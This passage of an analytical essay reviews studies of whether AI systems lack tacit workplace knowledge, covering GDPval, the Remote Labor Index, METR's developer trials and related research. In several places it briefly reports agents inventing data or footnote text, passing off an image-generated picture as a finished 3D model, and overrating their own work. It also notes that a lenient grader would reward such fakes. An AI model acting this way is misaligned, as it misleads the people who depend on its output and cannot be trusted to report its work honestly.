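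Neither experiment shows how an assistant would perform without the agent. At the American firm, agents rejected most of the assistant's suggestions. Knowing which ones to reject also takes skill, and the agents supplied it, much as people using a bread machine make up for what it lacks.

### Why this job is easy to learn from

Support agents deal with customers entirely through the chat window, so the chats are a nearly complete record of those dealings. The firm already scored the results to determine bonuses. Problems also recur, with two topics making up half of all chats and sixteen making up more than 90 per cent. A learning system can therefore compare the results when many agents handle the same problem in different ways.

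Few jobs have all of this. The clerk in the accounts office learns that the finance director is out by walking past his door, and no system logs that. A carpenter's employer may keep the invoice and a photograph of the finished stairs, but no record of how the carpenter marked the cut. Even in the call centre, some knowledge came from weekly meetings, where managers explained new software bugs and changes in tax rules that old chats could not contain. The authors note that the firm's product was fairly stable, and that an assistant could promote outdated practices where conditions change quickly.

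The records may also get worse as people come to rely on the assistant. Top agents followed its suggestions more often over time, even though doing so slightly lowered the quality of their chats. The next version of the assistant trains on those chats, so it may have fewer new solutions to learn. Brynjolfsson and colleagues saw no decline during their study, which covered only the first months of use.

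### Rules inferred from tutors' replies

The assistant never described what the top agents were doing. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, asked whether a language model could write such knowledge down as advice for beginners. They used excerpts from real online maths lessons with children aged about six to eleven. Each excerpt ended with a child's mistake, followed by an inexperienced tutor's reply and the reply an expert said she would have given. Earlier researchers had also interviewed four expert tutors and divided their reasoning into three steps: infer the type of error, choose a strategy and identify the intention behind it.

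Cho and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 320 of these excerpts and told it to extract the experts' way of thinking. It produced eight steps, such as acknowledging the child's effort, asking questions that lead her to the mistake and getting her to try again. Groups of 85 to 99 people with no experience of maths tutoring then read one set of steps, or none, and each person replied to five new mistakes. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring, and the table shows how far each group fell short of the experts on average.

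| What the novices read | Shortfall against experts |
|---|---|
| No steps | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o's steps, written without the excerpts | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o's steps from the excerpts, held to three | 0.46 |
| The experts' own three steps | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o's steps from the excerpts, any number | −0.09 |

Novices given the eight steps scored about as well as experts, and significantly better than novices given the experts' own account. Almost all of the advantage over the other novices was in scores for caring. The two groups of novices did not differ significantly on usefulness, which the researchers defined as helping a child find and correct her own mistake. About 60 per cent of replies from novices with the eight steps opened with something like "Good try".

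The title is therefore too strong. An expert tutor can surely say that it helps to praise the attempt first. The interview-based framework included encouragement, but only as one of many strategies. When GPT-4o also had to fit its advice into three steps, it did no better than the experts, so the format of the advice explains at least part of the difference. The knowledge the model recovered looks more like something the interviews failed to bring out clearly than something the tutors could not state.

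It did recover something specific to maths. In a companion test where GPT-4o wrote the replies, general tutoring tips from two university websites gave overall scores about as high as the eight steps did, but the eight steps scored 0.4 and 0.6 points higher on usefulness. Tips for tutors of writing did worse overall, even after the researchers swapped the writing terms for mathematical ones.

The scores should be treated with some caution. Eight experienced tutors rated a sample of replies, and their rankings agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's overall (a correlation of 0.71) but less well on usefulness (0.54). No children read the novices' replies, so we don't know whether they would help children learn more maths.

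### Preferences that written criteria miss

A harder test is whether records contain anything that still can't be put into words after a long search for the right ones. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for it in 317 million judgements that people had made about 2.8 million texts in the ordinary course of things. Editors had accepted or rejected articles, juries had awarded prizes, and readers had voted for jokes and stories. The judgements formed 42 prediction tasks across coding, mathematics, law, academic research, journalism, fiction and humour.

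For each task the researchers built three predictors. The first used only programs that check something definite, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests. The second added criteria written in words, such as "single-purpose, reviewable change", which a language model applied to each text. Software had generated these criteria by analysing which texts succeeded. The third was trained directly on the texts and judgements as well as the criteria scores, so it could pick up patterns that nobody had named.

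They scored a predictor by its AUC, which is the chance that it ranks a text people favoured above one they did not. Guessing gives 0.5. The share of predictable preference that programs and written criteria can account for is then

(AUC with programs and criteria − 0.5) / (AUC of the trained model − 0.5).

For readers' votes on short stories the two figures were 0.665 and 0.792, so the share is 0.165/0.292, or about 57 per cent. In academic research it was 64 per cent for prizes, 61 per cent for acceptance and 58 per cent for citations. In coding, mathematics, law and journalism it was at least 85 per cent for each field as a whole, though some coding and maths tasks fell well below that. The share for humour was higher than the authors had expected, at about 85 per cent for votes on jokes. Programs alone recovered between 13 and 80 per cent.

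Adding criteria did not close the gap with the trained model. For the stories, the researchers went from 8 criteria to 144, which raised the AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, and they estimated that searching indefinitely would raise it only to 0.668. The trained model may also have used cues unrelated to quality, such as when someone posted a story. Removing those cues lowered its score towards 0.73, which narrowed the gap, but a gap remained even with better judges and better ways of combining the criteria.

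Spangher and colleagues still do not call the gap tacit knowledge, and they are right to be careful. Two people who read texts with a large gap could often name what the texts had in common, such as clear writing, a twist or a new idea. Whether an idea is new depends on what else people have written. The trained model had seen thousands of other texts from the same source, while the model applying the criteria saw only the text it was judging. Some of the gap may therefore be contextual knowledge that a person who had read as much could put into words. However, gaps tended to be larger where more people took part in a judgement, which fits Collins's view that some tacit knowledge belongs to a group and comes from taking part in its life.

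Even with an accuracy of 0.792, the trained model still ranks the less popular story first in about one pair out of five. Some of these errors come from chance or individual taste, which the researchers did not try to explain, and some may come from shared judgement that cannot be inferred from the text alone.

### Unstated is not the same as unrecorded

Step 2 of the argument, that most of the details work depends on are unrecorded, is weaker than it looks where a firm keeps the work itself along with its results. The usual evidence for it is that manuals omit these details and experts cannot explain them, but that shows only that nobody has stated them. The support agents never wrote a guide to calming customers, yet they left millions of examples of doing it. Similarly, readers' votes on stories reflect some preferences that are not covered by 144 written criteria.

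Step 3, that training captures only what somebody has recorded or simulated, rules out less than people tend to assume, because a record of skilled behaviour is also a record of at least part of the skill. If the accounting software logs the clerk's decisions, those logs could likewise capture at least part of her ability to spot bad invoices, though a model would learn nothing from whatever she noticed outside the software.

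An AI system can also ask people for facts that they could state but have never recorded. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts* (Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that starts with the name and column headings of a company data table, asks employees what the table means, and then questions whomever they recommend. In 864 trials with employees simulated by language models, the program pieced together a full description 94.9 per cent of the time, sometimes without reaching the one specialist who knew everything. Real employees may be busy, mistaken or unwilling to give away the knowledge that makes them worth employing.

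## Professional and freelance tasks turned into AI tests

A company that wants an AI system to know something can ask its employees, as the interviewing program did. Some test designers have asked experienced workers to write down in advance everything a stranger would need to do a task. The AI receives that document along with any files. OpenAI built GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks, this way. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI did much the same with freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

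In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 39 per cent win rate against experienced professionals on GDPval, but it produced acceptable work for only 1.7 per cent of the freelance projects. Both tests included full written briefs, so unrecorded details probably explain little of the gap.

### Missing context and poor execution

Suppose an AI system pays the double-billing supplier twice. If nobody told it about the supplier's habit, the cause is missing context, meaning the system lacked a fact about the setting. If it had a note about the habit and paid twice anyway, the cause is poor execution.

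Some failures fall between poor execution and missing context. Last year's emails might mention the duplicate invoices, and the system might have had access to those emails but not searched them. A good bookkeeper would have looked, so it makes sense to call this poor execution wherever finding such information is part of the job. But it is easy to confuse with missing context, because one sentence of instruction would also have prevented the mistake.

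Changing one thing at a time helps to distinguish missing context from poor execution. If the same system does better with more information, it lacked context before. If a more capable system succeeds with the same information, the earlier one probably executed poorly, although the better system may have guessed what was missing, as an experienced worker might.

Poor execution can still come from a lack of tacit knowledge. A jeweller may be unable to explain how she knows that a setting looks cheap, but she uses that knowledge with every customer. An AI system without it would make poor rings for everybody, however much it knew about each customer.

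### How OpenAI built GDPval

As Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues explain in *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI started with the nine sectors that each account for more than 5 per cent of US GDP. Within those sectors it picked the mainly computer-based occupations with the highest total wages. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year in total. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned pieces of their own past work into 1,320 tasks. OpenAI has published 220 of these, five for each occupation, and bases its main results on them.

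A task consists of a request, usually with files to work from, and the expert's finished work, which may be a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a design drawing. Every task went through at least three human reviews. One reviewer had to confirm that someone else in the occupation could complete the task with the information provided. This check makes the test fairer but also removes whatever only an insider would know.

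To score a model, OpenAI gives the model's work and the expert's to another professional in the same occupation, without saying which is which. The grader reads the request and the files and then ranks the two, which takes more than an hour on average. Each model attempted every public task three times, and three graders judged each attempt. Agreement between graders was about 71 per cent. Some graders could probably guess which work came from an AI, since OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes and xAI's Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

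### Results, and the cost of checking them

The best model in the first round was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Graders rated 47.6 per cent of its work as good as the expert's or better. GPT-5 had a win rate of 39.0 per cent, against 12.5 per cent for OpenAI's older GPT-4o. *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), an essay by a researcher at Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, reports that GPT-5.2 had matched the professionals by February 2026 and that Claude Opus 4.6 probably did better, but that AI's effects on the economy remained muted.

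One reason may be that somebody has to check the work. Let H be the time an expert needs to do a task, M the time the model needs, R the time the expert needs to review the model's work, and w the model's win rate. If the expert lets the model try once and does the task herself whenever the result falls short, the average time is

M + R + (1 − w)H.

For GPT-5, Patwardhan and colleagues put the expert's time to do a task alone (H) at 404 minutes and her time to review the model's work (R) at 109. The model took between four and five minutes. With the chance that its work is good enough to use (w) at 0.39, the expected total is about 360 minutes, including the time she spends redoing work that falls short. The model is 90 times as fast as the expert, but using it makes her only 1.12 times as fast as she would be alone. With GPT-4o, she would have been slower than working alone.

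The formula understates the model's usefulness, because it counts any work that loses to the expert's as useless. OpenAI had other experts re-examine the tasks GPT-5 had lost. They judged about 29 per cent of this work bad or catastrophic, with catastrophic meaning something like a wrong diagnosis or an insult to a customer. In 23 per cent of cases they preferred the model's version. Most of the rest was usable but weaker than the expert's. However, the graders needed to know only what was in the request and the files. A reviewer in a real firm would also have to notice whether a report contradicts what the director told a client last week.

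### What GDPval leaves out

Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that GDPval has no physical work and no tasks that involve extensive tacit knowledge, personal data, proprietary software or communication between people. They also note that the model can't ask questions or revise its work after comments. Each prompt gives the full context, but they write that in a real job it often takes effort to find out what needs doing.

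Most of what made the accounts clerk useful, such as her ability to spot a bad invoice, falls outside these limits. The remaining task would be a request to reconcile a set of attached invoices, with a sentence about the supplier who bills twice.

However, the graders rated 89 per cent of the public tasks as well specified, meaning that the instructions were about as clear and detailed as they would expect at work, and only 8 per cent as underspecified. Perhaps professionals get clear instructions more often than the four-step argument assumes. But a request can also look complete when the right files come with it, whereas in an office the reader would first have to work out which files she needed.

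### Shorter prompts

An appendix to the GDPval paper describes an experiment in which the researchers shortened the requests to 42 per cent of their original length on average. They left out details such as where to find particular data in the files, how to approach the problem and how to format the finished work. Expert graders found that GPT-5 did worse on these versions. It struggled in particular to work out the missing context.

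The researchers changed the information in the prompt and kept the model the same, so the experiment is good evidence that GPT-5's score depends partly on that information. It does not separate the two causes of failure, because the researchers removed several pieces of information at once. The data were still in the files, so a model that failed to find them executed poorly. But the format depended on somebody's preference, and GPT-5 had to guess it because it could not ask, as a new employee could, whether a manager wanted slides or a memo.

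Patwardhan and colleagues don describe any trial of professionals working from the short requests, and professionals might have done worse with them too. The test also used an earlier version of the public tasks, so its win rates can't be compared with the main results. The missing details concerned the assignment rather than the firm, so the experiment provides little evidence about facts such as the supplier's billing habit, which can't be found in the attached files.

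### Why the models lost

With the full prompts, models mostly lost for reasons other than missing information. Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they failed to follow written instructions. Gemini and Grok often promised a file but did not produce it, or ignored the data they were given. GPT-5 followed instructions better and lost mainly because of formatting. All the models sometimes invented data or miscalculated.

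GPT-5's formatting errors are a good example of the small details Salvatier wrote about. More than half of the PDF files it made contained black squares, probably where the fonts could not display unusual characters. A person would see the squares as soon as she opened the file, but GPT-5 looked at images of its finished work only 15 per cent of the time.

The researchers then wrote a general prompt instructing the model to avoid the characters that showed up as black squares, and to convert every page to an image and inspect it before submitting its work. The model then inspected its pages 97 per cent of the time, and the black squares disappeared. The share of PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors fell only from 86 to 64 per cent. The prompt and some changes to the software around the model together raised its win rate by about five percentage points.

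One set of instructions, mainly about checking, worked across many occupations, so nobody had to explain the black squares separately for legal, nursing and estate agency tasks. This counts against step 4 of the argument, but somebody still had to notice the problem and supply the instructions.

### How the Remote Labor Index works

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, used projects that people, mostly freelancers on the website Upwork, had already completed. They kept 240 of the initial 550, worth about $144,000 in total. The work includes video, graphic design, 3D models, architecture, music and web games. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

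Each project has a written brief, the input files and the freelancer's finished work. The brief and files must contain everything needed to complete the job. When something was missing, the researchers asked the freelancer for it, which suggests that some of the original briefs were not enough on their own. For a few projects, they told the evaluators to ignore features of the freelancer's version that were not in the brief. A client may have requested those features in conversation, or the freelancer may have added them unprompted.

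The researchers left out jobs that require contact with the client, teamwork, physical work or access to the client's live systems. They also left out work that takes months to judge, such as raising a website's position in search results. They tested AI agents, which are models set up to take actions such as opening files and running programs. The agents' prompt included the instruction "Do not ask any questions."

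Three evaluators compared the agent's work with the professional's, usually for no more than 20 minutes each, and decided by majority whether it passed. The work passed if it satisfied the brief at least as well as the professional's and a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. The evaluators agreed 94 per cent of the time, partly because most failures were easy to see.

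Freelance work is easier to turn into AI tests than most employment. A client who hires a stranger online has to explain the job in writing anyway, and tends to keep hard-to-explain jobs for people who already know the business.

### One brief in detail

One of the briefs asks for three designs for an existing bathroom and six ways to furnish the rest of the apartment, with detailed plans for the best one. A designer employed by the owner would have to find out much of the information in the brief.

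| The brief supplies | How a designer would otherwise find out |
|---|---|
| An official floor plan, photographs and extra measurements | Visit the apartment with a camera and a tape measure |
| What the numbers on the plan mean, and which room is which | Ask the owner, or learn the conventions of such plans |
| A door between the living room and the veranda | Notice it during the visit |
| The position of the toilet | Ask the owner, and perhaps check the pipes |
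| Feet and inches for furniture, although the plan is metric | Ask who will be using the drawings |
| That an electrician will plan the circuits and a contractor will check dimensions on site | Find out who else is working on the job |
| The file types, image size and number of views | Ask what the owner needs |

The first row alone represents much of a day's work. Someone went to the apartment, decided what to measure and noticed that the plan needed additions. Before the agent starts, a person has dealt with that particular floor and those walls, as Salvatier's father did with his stairs.

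Even so, the brief does not mention a budget, the owner's taste or the number of people who will live there, which an employed designer would normally ask about. These gaps hardly affect the score because the evaluators ask whether a reasonable client would accept the work, so an agent could pass with a dark green bathroom that the actual owner would hate.

Three newer models attempted this project in 2026 and failed for other reasons. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of the bathroom that it had made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was malformed and had no surface materials. Knowing more about the owner would not have helped it build the walls properly.

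### From 2.5 to about 16 per cent

At the launch in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5 per cent. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 2.1 per cent, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.8 per cent. Manus's successful projects were worth $1,720 out of a total of $144,000.

In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gave results for three newer models: 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.5, 8.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8 per cent for Anthropic's Fable 5. Clark (2026), in the 6 July newsletter *Import AI 464*, gives 16.1 per cent for Fable 5, as does an excerpt from the Center's own announcement on the website Human Progress. The Center must have revised its number.

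The figures probably differ because the first covered only some of the projects. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, evaluators had scored 218 of the 240 when the US government restricted access to the model. A rate of 16.1 per cent means 35 successes out of 218. If Fable 5 had failed the other 22, its rate would have been 35 out of 240, or 14.6 per cent. The later figure fits 38 out of 240, so it seems that evaluators later scored the remaining projects and accepted three. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the leaderboard for the test, also listed 15.80 per cent on 23 July 2026, with Fable 5 in first place.

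The rise reflects changes in how the agents were tested as well as better models. At the launch, researchers capped each agent's spending at $30 per project. By July they allowed up to 24 hours and $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and provided more than 30 professional programs for tasks such as 3D modelling and video editing. They also had a second agent review the work as a demanding client would and send it back for changes. The Center for AI Safety found this review especially useful because agents tend to be too optimistic about their own work.

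These changes gave the agents no new information about the client. The briefs stayed the same while the number of successes rose from 6 to 38, so on at least 32 projects the earlier agents had enough information or could have inferred it. The later agents succeeded because of better skill, better tools and more checking. This doesn't prove that the other 202 briefs give an AI enough information, but each came from a professional whose own work on the project had been good enough.

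### Why the two scores differ

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320, of which 220 public | 240, of which 10 public |
| Median time for a professional | 5 hours (public tasks) | 11.5 hours |
| What the AI receives | Full request and files | Full brief and files |
| A success is work that | a professional rates as good as the expert's or better | a reasonable client would accept and that meets the brief as well as the freelancer's |
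| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.7% |
| Best result at launch | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% (Manus) |
| Later result | Parity (GPT-5.2, reported February 2026) | 15.8% (Fable 5, July 2026) |

Windfall Trust's *Brief #1*, a newsletter, attributes the difference to the content and context of the tasks. Content is the more likely explanation, since both tests supply the context, and an agent that writes an excellent report may still be unable to animate a 60-second advertisement. Mazeika and colleagues say GDPval covers work such as writing, web search and administration, at which models were already good. They left most writing jobs out of their own test because AI could already do many of them and including them would have revealed little. That exclusion alone lowers the score.

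Project length is a less convincing explanation. Win rates on GDPval fall as tasks get longer, but the Center for AI Safety found that success on the Remote Labor Index was no lower on projects that had taken a professional more hours. Agents took minutes to finish some digital art and coding work that would have taken a person hours, but they failed at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly.

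The types of failure also point to problems with execution. Mazeika and colleagues sorted the evaluators' comments from roughly 400 evaluations by type of failure, and a piece of work could have more than one.

| Fault | Share of the agents' work |
|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% |
| Incomplete | 35.7% |
| Corrupted or unusable files | 17.6% |
| Inconsistencies between files | 14.8% |

Lack of context is not the problem when an agent delivers eight seconds of video for a brief that asks for eight minutes, changes the shape of a house from one picture to the next, or produces a floor plan that does not match the sketch. Poor quality is harder to classify, but the examples are childlike drawings and robotic voices, which hardly any client would want.

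These categories could not have revealed much missing context. The evaluators saw the brief, the files and the professional's work, but they had never met the client. If the client wanted something that none of these showed, they would not have counted its absence as a fault. We can fairly conclude that poor execution explains most of the failures on this test, but not that it would explain most failures in a workplace, where people want things they haven't written down.

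### Standards that criteria did not capture

Mazeika and colleagues first tried to judge projects with detailed lists of criteria. They switched to an overall judgement because they found that work could meet every item on a list and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design. Spangher and colleagues found a similar limit with readers' votes on short stories.

One project asks for a new version of an engagement ring with a differently shaped stone. The client supplies a photograph and a table of specifications. Fable 5's ring was much better than those of earlier models, but the Center for AI Safety still called it unprofessional because the prongs that hold the stone were crude and rounded. A brief would not normally explain how to shape a prong, since the client expects a jewellery designer to know. This knowledge may well be tacit, but it isn't specific to one client,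 because good prongs look much the same for any client. The flaw therefore supports the view that training misses some of a trade's knowledge, but not the claim that an AI must learn each workplace separately.

Such standards are also hard to put into an automatic grader. The Center built one, an agent that opens both pieces of work and decides whether a client would accept the AI's version. The researchers adjusted it to agree with human judgements of older models, then tried it on two newer ones. People had passed 6.25 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects and 8.33 per cent of Opus 4.8's, but the grader passed 17.9 per cent and 18.8 per cent. The Center attributes the gap to the grader's limited skill with professional software. For example, to catch the fake bathroom picture, it would have had to open the 3D model and look at the walls.

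Reinforcement learning usually needs an automatic grader, so this also matters for training. A grader that accepts the fake picture would train a model to produce more fakes.

### An Epoch AI researcher's own tasks

Both benchmarks use tasks prepared for strangers. The researcher who wrote Epoch AI's essay instead gave agents three tasks from their actual job, spent 30 to 60 minutes on each, and judged none of the results good enough to use. This is one person's opinion of a few attempts with early 2026 agents, but the essay describes the failures in enough detail to classify them.

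The first task was to rebuild an interactive web page for an economic model with more than forty adjustable settings. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had the paper with the equations, the existing page, a description of the graphs and the range of each setting. It produced a working page, but many of the page's economic predictions were far from the official ones, and a feature for comparing settings was missing. This looks like poor execution, because the agent could have checked its numbers against the existing page. It may also have lacked a little context, since the original developers had worked back and forth with the model's designers, and the researcher thought that fixing instabilities in the calculations would take repeated inspection of the graphs.

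The second task was to write an article about how well people had forecast AI progress in 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 had the survey questions, the results and links to several earlier articles as a guide to style. It made errors of execution, leaving out some of the questions and all of the graphs and explaining one result with claims it gave no evidence for. The writing was also stiff and did not explain terms the way the researcher wanted, and the researcher cites insufficient context about personal preferences as one cause.

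The researcher then supplied some of that context in about forty comments over two rounds. Graphs and links appeared, but other problems remained and new ones arose, such as labels in the wrong part of a graph. Starting again eventually seemed easier to the researcher. If missing context had been the main problem, the comments should have helped more. The researcher's preferences may have been too hard to state in comments, but that wouldn't explain the misplaced labels.

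The third task was to move a finished article from Google Docs to Epoch's website and to Substack, a newsletter service. This is a routine job that normally takes the researcher about two hours. Substack doesn't accept tables, so the staff take screenshots of them from a preview of the website. Footnotes are lost in copying, so somebody has to add them by hand. The website also needs a new file with the right labels in the right place.

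The agents mostly failed before these details could matter. Claude, working through a web browser, could not copy the whole text and began reading it from a series of screenshots. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser agent, copied the main text into Substack but did not use Substack's footnote feature, left out some of the notes and invented the text of the others. One sentence of instruction might have led it to the right feature, but any workplace would expect copied footnotes to match the original.

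The researcher gave even odds that AI would manage the web page by late 2027, the transfer by mid-2028 and the article by late 2028 or early 2029. The article's date was later because the researcher expected AI companies to improve writing more slowly than coding, since writing earns them less and its quality is harder to measure. Missing context had little effect on the date, as the researcher thought it should not be very hard to tell an AI about a writer's preferences.

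That may underestimate the importance of local details, since an agent that can't copy a page of text never reaches the steps where they matter. Once agents can move the text and footnotes reliably, they will run into the problem that Substack won't accept a table. They will then have to work out that a screenshot will do, or somebody at Epoch will have to tell them.

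## Programmers working in code they know well

The Epoch AI researcher tried agents on three tasks from one job and relied only on personal judgement to assess them. In 2025, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, ran a controlled test of everyday work with programmers who had spent years on the same projects. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reported that the programmers took longer when they could use AI.

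### The 2025 trial

The 16 developers contributed to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. On average, the projects were ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had worked on them for five years. Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI for each task.

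For 136 tasks the developers could use any AI tool, or none if they thought it wouldn't help. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They did the other 110 tasks without generative AI. The researchers estimated

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1,

so a negative S would mean that AI saved time. They put S at +19 per cent. The raw averages gave +34 per cent, but the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder, and the researchers used the developers' forecasts to correct for that.

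The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20 per cent. Economics experts predicted a saving of 39 per cent, and machine learning experts predicted 38 per cent. The developers understood their own work well enough to tell fairly well which tasks would take longest, but they misjudged how AI affected the time they took.

Earlier trials had found large gains. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng and colleagues asked programmers to write a basic web server, a task that required no knowledge of an existing project. Those with an AI assistant finished 56 per cent faster.

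### A line of code that nobody explained

Becker and colleagues looked at 21 possible reasons for the slowdown. One was "implicit repository context". A repository stores a project's code and its change history, and the implicit context is what experienced developers know about the code that no document explains.

One developer gave the example of a line of code that has to stay because of a "weird case of backwards compatibility", meaning that new versions of the program must still work with something made for an old one. The developers knew what data would pass through the code, but this developer found it very hard to convey that to the model. Another developer compared the AI to a new contributor who makes edits in the wrong place.

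Suppose the line reads dates in a format that the program stopped using in 2016. It looks redundant, and none of the project's tests uses an old file. If an AI tool deletes the line while tidying up, the program will still pass every test, but a few users will be unable to open their old files. Becker and colleagues call knowledge of why such a line matters tacit, but as with the builder's guide holes, a developer could explain it in a sentence if she remembered that it needed explaining.

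### How strong the evidence for missing context is

Becker and colleagues concluded that five factors probably contributed to the slowdown.

| Factor | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| Too much optimism about AI | Developers overestimated its benefit before and after the trial |
| Familiarity with the project | The slowdown was larger on tasks that developers rated as familiar |
| Large, complex projects | Developers reported that AI did worse in them |
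| Unreliable output | Developers accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9 per cent of their time checking and cleaning up its work |
| Implicit repository context | Developers reported that AI lacked it |

The evidence for the last is among the weakest, since it consists only of remarks by developers who had misjudged whether AI was saving them time. Still, a remark that an edit was in the wrong place is easier to believe than an estimate of hours saved.

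The factors also overlap. If the AI proposes deleting the line that reads old dates and the developer refuses, the refusal counts as unreliable output, even though missing context caused it. The result for familiar tasks also has another explanation. A developer who already knows the fix can type it in at once, so even an AI with complete information about the project would save her little time. The tool also sometimes supplied information its user lacked. In one case, Cursor found a helper function for tests that the developer hadn't known existed.

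METR randomised access to AI but not how much the AI could find out about a project, which depended on the tool and on what each developer chose to tell it. The trial is therefore good evidence that access to early-2025 AI slowed these developers down, but it doesn't show how much of the 19% slowdown came from missing context. To find that out, researchers would have to give the AI notes on the project's conventions for only a random half of the tasks.

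A later study tests project conventions a little more directly. METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 AI-written changes from three projects. They would have rejected roughly half of the changes that had passed the automatic tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency among reviewers. That inconsistency was considerable, since the maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of a sample of human-written changes that the projects had adopted. Some of the rejected changes ignored the project's standards, but The Decoder points out that many did not solve the problem. Projects also write down some of their standards, and an agent that ignores a written style guide has carried out the task poorly.

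The agents in that study had one attempt and no reviewer comments, while a human contributor would normally get to revise the work. METR thought better instructions could fix many of the faults.

### Developers who won't work without AI

The 2025 slowdown was measured with models that are now several generations old. METR began a second experiment with newer tools in August 2025, but Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explained in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why they did not trust its results. The table gives the estimates from both experiments, as METR (2026) reported them.

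| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The original 16, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten of them who returned | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new recruits | −4% | −15% to +9% |

By then many developers disliked working without AI, and some declined to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

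If a developer has two such tasks and eight on which AI makes no difference, AI saves her 36 hours. If she submits only the eight, the measured saving will be zero. A few developers also failed to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and others found it hard to record their time because they did something else while an agent worked. METR believes the true gain was probably larger than its estimates, but it doesn't know by how much.

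The new recruits came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and less mature ones. If unwritten history were the main obstacle, they would probably have gained more than the returning developers, but they seem to have gained less. This is weak evidence because the confidence intervals are wide and the selection effects are strong.

METR has since tried a design in which nobody has to work without AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants spent eight hours speeding up a program that trains a model, with help from either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight. But everyone worked on the same prepared task, so we can learn little from the result about developers working in their own code.

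Anthropic's staff work in their own code, and in October 2026 they reported being about 12 times as productive with the company's best internal model, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR, which spent eleven weeks examining the company's research, regarded those answers as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR did conclude that AI accounted for most of a recent doubling in the pace at which Anthropic's models improve. But it warns in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

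Experienced developers probably work faster with current AI, but nobody has a trustworthy randomised estimate of how much faster they are in mature code they know well.

### 802 developers at one company

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent figures for everyday work in a firm, though the study did not use random assignment. It followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, and merging it makes it part of the product.

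Active developers submitted an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. In their main estimate, He and colleagues attribute a smaller increase to AI, a factor of 1.46. They used the same kind of comparison as the call-centre study. Output rose by about 12 per cent when a developer began using AI and kept rising with use.

The size of the effect is uncertain, because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. The simplest analysis, which treats adoption as a single step, gives an average gain of 42 per cent. Two methods that compare adopters only with developers who had not yet adopted the tools give gains of about 14 and 18 per cent, neither of which is significant at the 5 per cent level. He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows over time.

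Developers can open more pull requests without doing more work. METR avoided this problem by having developers define their tasks before the coin flip, whereas He and colleagues could only check for signs of padding, and found few. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers were not simply splitting their work into smaller pieces.

The share of pull requests that the company merged fell from 91 to 85 per cent. The share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. These figures suggest that quality did not suddenly collapse, but the company had also changed how it checked the code. People reviewed 89 per cent of pull requests at first and 68 per cent by the end, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The merge rate is a weaker measure of quality if reviewers became more lenient, and the revert rate leaves out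 faults that nobody noticed.

The result most relevant to missing context is that adopting AI raised output by 44 per cent in repositories created since 2022, but by an estimated 12 per cent in older ones. The smaller increase could be due to chance. We would expect this difference if unwritten history makes AI less useful, because old code has had more time to accumulate lines like the one that reads 2016 dates. However, the newer repositories also use more modern technology, which the AI may handle better, and old code may be harder to change even for someone who knows its history.

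### Why programmers leave good records

Software developers record their work more thoroughly than almost anyone else. The repository keeps every version of the code, with the author and date of each change and usually a short explanation. Bug reports and reviewers' comments often survive as well. An AI tool working on the line about old dates could look up the change that introduced it, find a complaint from someone whose file wouldn't open, and work out the convention even though no manual describes it.

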